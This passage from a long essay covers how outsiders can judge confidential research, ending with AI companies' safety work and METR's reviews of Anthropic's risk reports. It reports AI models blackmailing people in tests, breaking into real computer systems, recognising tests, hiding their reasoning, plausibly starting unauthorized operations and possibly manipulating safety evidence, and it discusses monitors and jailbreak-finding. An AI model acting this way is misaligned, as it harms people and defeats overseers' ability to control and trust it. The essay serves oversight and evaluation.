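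Hindsight makes it even harder to judge the evaluators fairly. Online shopping has made the importance of GCHQ's invention obvious, but in 1973 hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography, and Cocks admits he did not foresee the change. If GCHQ's managers had estimated a 5 percent chance of a mass market for encryption within 25 years, the fact that one appeared would not show that they had reasoned badly. As with gatekeepers' forecasts, a single outcome is too little evidence.

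Even an opened file may not show that managers were wrong to stop a project. If nobody outside GCHQ had developed Ellis's idea, the file would contain a clever proof and a sensible explanation of why the idea was too expensive, and historians would probably agree with the managers.

### A fairer test

An organization could avoid much of this by planning the disclosure before it knows how the research will turn out. At each major decision, its evaluators would write down specific predictions with dates and probabilities, then seal them in a file. An outside auditor could hold its digital fingerprint. After a fixed time, someone would open the file and score the predictions.

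Exxon's projections came close to this by accident, since they gave years and temperatures that anyone could later check. Teller and Woodruff could have made checkable forecasts too. Suppose officials had asked each of them in 1984 how likely it was that a test would reach the brightness planned for the original design, Excalibur, by the end of 1995. If Teller had said 80 percent and Woodruff 10 percent, and no test had reached it, Teller's squared error would have been 0.64 (0.8²) and Woodruff's 0.01 (0.1²). One such result would be weak evidence, but the average over 50 varied questions would give officials a good idea of whose optimism to discount.

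Predictions cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so the organization should also open a random sample of whole projects, drawn from a complete list kept from the start that includes the projects it stopped. It could then estimate how often managers misjudged projects, which it could not do from even a long list of famous scandals. Suppose it opens 60 files out of several thousand after fifteen years, and reviewers find that managers misjudged 12 of them. The rate of misjudgment is then probably between 10 and 30 percent. If the reviewers find none, the rate is probably below 5 percent.

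To limit hindsight, reviewers could first read each file only up to the date of the decision and say what they would have done. A second group would then find out what happened next and whether anyone elsewhere had succeeded with the same idea. This would work for most projects, though not for RSA, which any cryptographer would recognize. If the files were still too sensitive to publish, cleared reviewers could read them and release only the totals.

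The right delay before a review depends on the research. After five years, GCHQ's reviewers would have seen that other people had published the idea but not that anyone could make money from it. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable only around 2000, so a review of their 1982 projection after ten years would have come too early. An organization could open some files after ten years and others after twenty-five, if it fixed the dates in advance.

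The main objection is that people may write less candidly if they know a stranger will read the file. Some would, but candid opinions also go unrecorded under the existing arrangements. George Dacey, who investigated Woodruff's complaint for the Energy Department, thought Batzel had been entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing. Dacey also conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented them more fully. A sealed prediction would have let Woodruff record his objections without sending anyone a letter.

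## Judging unpublished safety research inside AI companies

Safety research at AI companies aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. Companies often replace the models studied within months, so opening the files after ten years would be too late for most of this research. Outsiders who want to know whether the work is good have to judge it while much of it is still secret.

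### What stays inside, and why

Much of the unpublished work is unglamorous. Researchers try a method for making a model more honest, it fails, and they move on without publishing the result. A company tests a model before release and publishes only a summary. It keeps secret the details of its production safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests, to make them harder to get around. It may also hold back safety work that would help competitors build more capable models. That category is hard to define. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they rate highly, began as an alignment technique and then helped make chatbots a commercial success.

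Results often go unpublished without anyone deciding to keep them secret. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shares some minor findings informally because it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about them". Even smaller findings presumably stay in somebody's notes. Other work comes out late. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is the public version of a document its author wrote for Anthropic's staff about a month earlier.

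Security is another reason. Anthropic removes passages from its published safety plans so that attackers learn less about its protections, but also to protect its intellectual property. Readers can't tell which reason explains a given gap.

Commercial and reputational reasons for withholding research are harder to document. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones.

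The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are less detailed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there described a growing number of hurdles to publishing, and found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's alignment team remembered being mostly free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers described similar freedom at their company, one in 2023 and one in 2025. The later one added that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

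These are all anecdotes from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, and none is newer than 2025. They show that these companies leave some safety research unpublished, but not how much, or how often the reason is commercial. The reasons matter because each leads companies to withhold a different kind of result.

| Reason for withholding | What it tends to hide | Outsiders' impression of the research |
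|---|---|---|
| Writing it up takes too long | Small or negative results | Slightly too good |
| Competitors could use it | Methods that work | Too bad |
| Attackers could use it | Safeguards and their weaknesses | Could be wrong either way |
| It would look bad | Alarming tests and unsolved problems | Too good |

Companies publish some bad news. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The team later explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) why it had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. But publishing bad news can bring unfavorable coverage. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, some readers complained that the press was punishing the only company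 that had released such findings.

### Anthropic grades its own goals

Since February 2026 Anthropic has announced some of its safety goals in advance. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives each goal a target date, and for many of them the company said how confident it was of reaching the goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goals the company has finished or changed, with the company's own verdict on each.

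| Goal | Target date | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on retaining customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29, with no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared met on July 8 |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
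| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Train and test Claude in line with its Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly unfinished |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside contestants | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |

These goals resemble the written criteria of a stage gate, because Anthropic sets them before it knows the results. At a gate, however, the judges control the project's money and have not done the work, whereas Anthropic sets the goals, does the work and judges the results itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary safety policy that includes the Roadmap, describes the goals as "not hard commitments". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company's "commitments" aren't binding either, so it needs new words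 for both. The objection is fair as regards missed goals, since outsiders can see no consequences for missing one.

The grades still deserve some trust. Every full-time employee can read the unredacted Roadmap, so many people could notice a false claim. Anthropic also expanded the channels for staff to report suspected violations of the policy, although a missed goal would presumably not count as one. And the company has admitted to shortcomings that nobody outside could have discovered.

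Its clearest success is the search for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all those people together. It built an automated system and compared its results with the outsiders' on eight questions, each tested against three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. This is strong evidence that the method works, even though the 24 results come from only eight questions and Anthropic judged them itself.

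Finding jailbreaks improves safety only if someone fixes them, and even then the gain may be small. Suppose a classifier has 100 weaknesses, and attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding each one within a year. The chance that they find at least one is 87 percent. If the project meets its goal in full and its automated system leads engineers to repair 30 of the weaknesses, that chance falls only to 76 percent.

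The report on customers' data is a simpler example. Its subject is relevant to safety because how long Anthropic keeps data affects how well it can detect misuse. The company finished the report three days early and had promised to follow it by either setting a new goal or announcing that it wouldn't set one. Five weeks later, it announced that it wouldn't. It said it had begun a major project on the same problem and that other internal processes would advance the work. The report may well have led to that project, but outsiders can't read the report and have no date by which to expect any change.

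While developing the prototype that checks which model produced an output, Anthropic began to sign all of its models' internal output. The signatures have since revealed one rare, harmless fault. This is limited evidence, but it shows that the check can detect a real problem.

The goal closest to alignment research had the least satisfactory result. Claude's Constitution is the public document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic kept it up to date and tested its models against it, but conceded that it had not challenged its own safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of the testing work that did not depend on interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. The shortfall seems to have come in the work it was more confident about, while interpretability became an important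 part of the tests. Outsiders could score these forecasts if Anthropic had given percentages.

The company also stopped checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews missed. Dropping a useless check is reasonable, but Anthropic had designed this one to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it may have missed others. Suppose the check covered 1,000 items and found no serious conflicts. That suggests that fewer than 0.3 percent of items contain one if the check catches every serious conflict, or fewer than 1.5 percent if it catches one in five. Anthropic could estimate the share it catches by planting known conflicts in the sample.

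Anthropic now has no dated goals for alignment, apart from a standing promise to publish changes to its Constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them. Its goals for security, safeguards and policy all have dates, the next on December 15. Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. That is a reasonable explanation, because a bad target can do harm, as AstraZeneca found when it used the number of compounds as a target. But outsiders can still check less in alignment than in the other three areas, even though alignment is where they most need to check.

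### Who uses a safety method

Use by other teams suggests that a safety method is valuable to people besides its researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team has such users. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on completely explaining how neural networks work, but over the past year it has shifted toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its tools are now used in monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The team also helps investigate incidents, such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems, by trying to establish what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

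As with the engine coating, such adoption shows the research's value only if its users can see the benefit, would suffer the harm it prevents, are free to refuse it and have no equally good alternative.

Anthropic's own testers were not entirely free to refuse to use interpretability, because a goal that the company retired in October required them to use it and to learn more from it than from the model's behavior. Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include interpretability evidence. A count of how often that evidence changed a conclusion would be more informative.

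The usual way to catch a misbehaving model is to read what it writes, including its written reasoning, but this is becoming less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that look directly inside a model would therefore be more useful than they were a year ago even if they had not improved.

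Users can see the benefit of safety research more easily when the failure it reduces is common. Suppose nine product teams adopt a training method that reduces how often a model wrongly claims to have finished a task, from 4 percent of tasks to 3. A team that checks 10,000 tasks will find about 100 fewer false claims. Suppose also that the one team running the company's internal coding agents adopts a monitor to stop a model from secretly tampering with its successor's training. The monitor halves the chance of tampering from 2 percent a year to 1. The team could learn little about the monitor's benefit from ten years without tampering, because that outcome is 82 percent likely without the monitor and 90 percent likely with it.

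If the training method saves each of the nine teams $1 million a year, it is worth $9 million a year. If tampering would do $5 billion of damage and the monitor lowers the yearly chance of it by one percentage point, the monitor is worth $50 million a year. A manager who counted adoptions would still rank it far below the training method. But nobody can check the $50 million estimate against experience. If the true chance of tampering were 0.02 percent a year and the monitor halved it, the monitor would be worth only $500,000 a year, and the manager would be right to rank the training method higher.

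The team using the monitor also deals with false alarms and slower work every day, but would not bear most of the $5 billion in damage, much of which would fall on people outside the company. Its decision to switch the monitor off is therefore weak evidence about the monitor's quality. If the team keeps it for years despite the nuisance, and no rule requires it to, that is better evidence that the monitor works than an ordinary adoption.

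Researchers can test safety methods on staged failures instead of waiting for real ones. Anthropic tests some of its methods on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If an old monitor catches 100 of 200 staged attempts at tampering and a new one catches 150, the new one is clearly better at catching attempts of that kind. A model that learned to tamper by accident might do so differently, so this result is weaker evidence than a count of real errors, but it is still much more useful than knowing how many teams installed the monitor.

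The interpretability team's move toward near-term work also resembles a pattern in corporate laboratories, where internal customers seldom look more than a few years ahead. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. When two expert groups give up the same ambition, it was probably producing results slowly, although the groups also follow each other's work and have employers that need safeguards soon, which may help explain the change. If they were wrong to give it up, tracking which tools people adopt will never show the mistake, because the tools that work might have produced won't have been built.

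### Asking an AI model to review secret work

A company could also have an AI model review its confidential research. The model can run on the company's own computers, so no additional person learns about the research. It could read the files of every project, including projects that managers stopped, whereas a visiting panel sees what the staff choose to present. The review is useful only if the model can assess research well.

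Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this on proposals for safety experiments. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had been strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person made the same choice 77 percent of the time. Nineteen AI models chose between the same proposals. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time, and none of the others did clearly better or worse than chance.

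Even Fable 5's result could be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would score about 60 percent on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored one proposal at a time, so it probably has some real judgment. If 13 reviewers were each right 60 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 77 percent of the time. But 13 copies of the same model would make mostly the same errors.

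Some of those errors would matter a great deal in a company. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, although the models and the human researchers had both been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. A reviewer with this bias would favor research that fits the managers' question, even when the best research shows that they asked the wrong one.

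The results for human reviewers are almost as discouraging. The researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals, with uncertain cases included. After discussion, and counting only the cases where they felt strongly confident, they agreed 68 percent of the time. An analysis of the transcripts attributed 17 percent of the disagreements to misread proposals, which more time might prevent. It attributed another 23 percent to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models, and 21 percent to different views of what makes research worthwhile. If a company lets in one outside expert to choose between two ordinary safety proposals, the choice may therefore reflect little more than that expert's taste.

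One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that both the people and the model had too little time and information. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model reasoned briefly and could not search the web. Both might do better with a day for each proposal and access to published research. A deeper limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed experiments. The test measures whether a model shares the researchers' preferences, so a model that predicted useful results better than they did could get a poor score.

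*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether models can judge if a proposal's methods are sound. It reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and compared models' verdicts with the referees' scores. The models were persistently too optimistic, and a gatekeeper with that fault would let bad projects continue.

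Models do much better if an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Each model designed experiments while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight problems, the true ratio of human to model computing could be anywhere from slightly over 1 to more than 4.

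AI agents have also beaten people at some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models several times larger. Public tests for these faults already existed, so the agents could measure their progress without relying on anyone's opinion.

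A company could have an AI model repeat a confidential experiment from the written method and report whether it gets the same result. This would restore some of the replication that secrecy prevents, without revealing the research to anyone new. People would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

An AI reviewer may also have a stake in the verdict. The company under review usually built and trained it and wrote its instructions, and the research may concern ways to control similar models. In its policy, Anthropic considers the possibility that AI systems inside a company could manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind these assessments, analysts carefully consider whether key evidence is suspect for this reason. A company could guard against this by using a rival's model as a second reviewer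 and by including old projects with known flaws among those under review. To keep the research confidential, the company would have to run the rival's model on computers it controls.

### Where AI differs from coatings and warheads

AI companies resemble engine makers and weapons laboratories in several ways that help an evaluator. They have to fund research before anyone knows what it will achieve, and their rivals employ people who could check it, as Livermore checks Los Alamos. They can also give outsiders access. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

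But a drug is eventually tested in patients and a coating in an engine, while a safeguard against an unprecedented catastrophe may never face a real test. AstraZeneca could learn from a series of Phase II failures, but an AI company can't safely learn that way, because a single failure of such a safeguard could be catastrophic.

Unlike a coating tested in a furnace, an AI model may also recognize a test and act differently, and Anthropic expects models to become better at this. Even honest and competent researchers could therefore record a success that doesn't hold outside the laboratory.

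Secrecy about safety research also harms the public more than ordinary commercial secrecy does. If an engine maker hides a better coating, a rival's engines wear out sooner, and the loss falls mainly on the rival and its customers. Suppose five AI companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one of them finds a method that halves its risk. If only that company uses the method, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.6 to 8.7 percent. If all five use it, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. The company's customers would also be safer if it shared the method, but few of them would pay extra for that, because everyone else would benefit without paying. An evaluator who cares about the public should therefore value a sound method that never left the company much less than the same method used by all five.

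AI companies could disclose their safety research much sooner than a weapons laboratory could. They mostly decide for themselves what to keep secret, and a former OpenAI researcher recalled that breakthroughs tended to spread informally anyway. Their secrets also seem to become harmless sooner. A warhead design stays dangerous for decades, but a failed attempt to make a model honest would probably be little use to an attacker once the company has retired that model. Methods that also make models more capable could stay sensitive for longer. For its other safety research, a company could publish a yearly list of the projects it had started, finished and abandoned, with a short account of each abandoned one.

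## Outside review of AI companies' confidential safety evidence

Some AI companies already publish accounts of their confidential work in risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much danger their AI models pose. Outside reviewers judge whether the evidence in a report supports the company's claims about danger, not whether the safety research behind it was worth funding or whether the company should have spent the money on something else.

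A review can still provide an expert judgment of the research, which is useful to anyone planning further experiments. If the company relies on a safety method to argue that its models are safe, the reviewers have to decide how strongly the method supports that argument. For example, Anthropic cited experiments in which auditors had found the faults planted in a model organism. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, objected that the faults were so broad and easy to trigger that any competent auditor would find them, and that the experiments were little evidence that Anthropic would catch subtler ones.

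A favorable verdict on the risk may have little to do with the quality of the research. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being capable of serious sabotage and a 10 percent chance of having goals that would lead it to try, and a monitor would miss half of all attempts. The risk is 0.05 percent. If the monitor were useless, the risk would be 0.1 percent, and a reviewer would still call it low. For a later model that is certainly capable, the risk would be 5 percent with the monitor and 10 percent without it, so the monitor would matter a great deal. METR agreed in 2025 that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low partly because the model was not very capable, so its agreement was only weak evidence that Anthropic's safety research was good. Reviewers also learn nothing about research that the company doesn't cite, such as a promising project it stopped.

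### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own experts write the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report.

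A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets this definition, so its duty to get a review depends on a judgment that reviewers would want to check.

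The condition about redactions has a little more protection, because Anthropic's board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps choose its directors, can also declare that a report omits too much. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request a review whether or not the two conditions hold. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

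Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, and they must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The reviewing organization and the people doing the review may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy doesn't rule out friendships with employees, which are common in a field this small.

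The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. Anthropic may remove passages only to comply with the law or to protect its legal rights, not merely because they are sensitive. It asks the reviewers to publish a commentary within 30 days. The chief executive has approved the report by then, so a critical review could embarrass the company but would come too late to inform that decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board sees the report.

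The commentary has to answer four questions about the report and four about its redactions.

| The report | The redactions |
|---|---|
| Does it contain enough information to assess the risks? | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Are the public reasons for removing it convincing? |
| Which key claims do the reviewers dispute, and why? | Do the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's? |
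| How could Anthropic reduce the risks further? | Does any removed material bear on the reviewers' main disagreements? |

The last question about redactions is probably the most useful to outsiders, because a reviewer who has read a removed passage can say whether it matters without revealing it. Apart from confidential information, reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

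### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began its first review in August 2025, before the policy provided for risk reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of its test data. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalized the models for writing down bad intentions, because such penalties could teach a model to hide them.

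Anthropic first replied that its training had put only negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR corrected Anthropic's belief about its own models, something no reader of the finished report could have done.

METR also wanted to know whether employees would give the same answers as their employer. It managed to interview only one employee who hadn't seen the company's responses, and found no substantial inconsistency. If a fifth of the relevant staff would have contradicted the company, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had an 80 percent chance of missing the disagreement, compared with about 4 percent for fifteen such interviews.

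An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and it found no issue serious enough to overturn that conclusion. METR removed more than 11 issues, because some of the final 12 were new. The shorter list shows that Anthropic's report became better argued, but not that its models became safer. Readers of the final review can't see most of the faults METR found in the draft.

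The remaining disagreements were few but important. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognize a test, or to act on bad goals, without reasoning about it in writing, but it judged this unlikely and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. It considered the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the removed material in general terms.

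In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the report after three weeks, so METR published a separate review of each version. In May it did the same for part of Anthropic's February risk report and told readers to rely on its review of the original (METR, 2026). Reviewing each version separately is a good way to keep faults on record after a company corrects them, because readers can see what the company wrote before it had help.

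The part that METR reviewed in May concerned the risk that a model could automate research. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's size and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Such an error can matter in a small survey. If 15 employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job, as many as 18 percent of their colleagues could plausibly think it can. If one of the 15 didn't answer and would have said "yes", that figure rises to 28 percent.

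METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the section's conclusion, but only because of evidence beyond what the original report provided. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, and it still found the argument inadequate after Anthropic proposed changes.

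Two more reviews followed in the autumn, covering different parts of the August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their own work "relatively lightweight". They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The right to veto went well beyond what the company's policy allows in a compulsory review, but Anthropic had engaged these reviewers before it announced better terms in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

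METR had far more access for the other review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It wouldn't have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

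In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is the most important disagreement in any of the reviews, because crossing such a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger precautions. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. If progress had doubled in speed, those weeks brought as much change as thirty-two weeks did before.

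| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the review | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal files, answers to questions | Checked it for secrets, changed nothing | Risk low |
| May 2026 | The report and some nonpublic material | – | Risk very low, but the report didn't show it |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, did neither | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
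| November 2026 | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact nonpublic information | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR's greater access came with limits on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. This is believable, since evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research would also show others how to do the same. But it means the public will see the least evidence where the danger is growing fastest. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

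### One exercise with four companies

In the reviews of Anthropic's reports, the company made the case and METR looked for weaknesses in it. An evaluator can also gather the evidence and build the case itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without the company's knowledge or permission.

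METR first wrote private reports using confidential information from the companies. Each company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. METR wrote the public report, published in May 2026, and no company had the right to approve the final text. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, the exercise found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, but not to make them hard to shut down. The exercise left out the possibility that AI systems might weaken human control in less direct ways. Four competing companies let the same outsiders examine their internal problems and publish an unwelcome answer, which is more than most secret organizations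 have ever allowed.

However, any company could also have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. Such withdrawals can bias what the public sees in the same way as selective publication. If one company in five receives an alarming private report and half of those companies withdraw, only one in nine of the remaining companies will have received an alarming report. METR could promise to announce how many companies had started, but there are so few large AI companies that readers would soon guess which one had left.

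METR disclosed that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account and that it needed their goodwill to carry it out. It also disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research center that hosted some of those employees. Such ties probably helped METR get access and understand what it was shown, but they also make it harder to report that a friend's work is dangerous.

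### Levels of assurance and legal duties

An "audit" of an AI company can mean anything from an afternoon reading one document to a year working inside the company. To make the difference clear, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Level 1 is a short audit of particular AI systems with limited access to private information, much like the better outside tests that companies already commissioned. At level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company as well as its models. At the higher levels, they rely less and less on the company's honesty. Level 4 calls for continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and it could support an international treaty.

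Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. METR's October 2025 review would probably rank near level 1, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic nearer to level 2. Neither could have exposed a company that carefully falsified its records. The scale measures how thoroughly auditors examined a company, so a company's level does not show whether it is safe.

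California law requires less than this, and European law somewhat more. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must say how far outside evaluators took part, but don't have to use any. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. But the original could matter in a later lawsuit, because a court might compare it with the public version.

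The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must send regulators a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Most of this stays between the company and the regulators. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

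### How these reviewers compare with cleared boards

AI companies mostly pick their own reviewers, as the Naval Research Laboratory did. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval gives Anthropic a buffer, like the university that stood between Sandia and its review panels. But there are few qualified candidates, so the same names recur. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, had reportedly turned down a chance to be bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so it will be more of a consultant than a judge.

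AI reviewers have gained most in access. The Army's 48 reviewers each spent two and a half days on their visits in 2024, or about 24 working weeks altogether. METR's small team spent roughly 27 working weeks at Anthropic on a single question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

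Outside evaluators have a good reason to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to do more of this work, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument, but it is right about the timing. Similarly, an Army panel that saw only the finished coating would not learn about samples that had cracked in the furnace.

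Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can reveal problems before the reviewers read it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff collecting records to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It might have found the fourth incident eventually, but its staff were gathering the records because an outside reviewer was going to read them.

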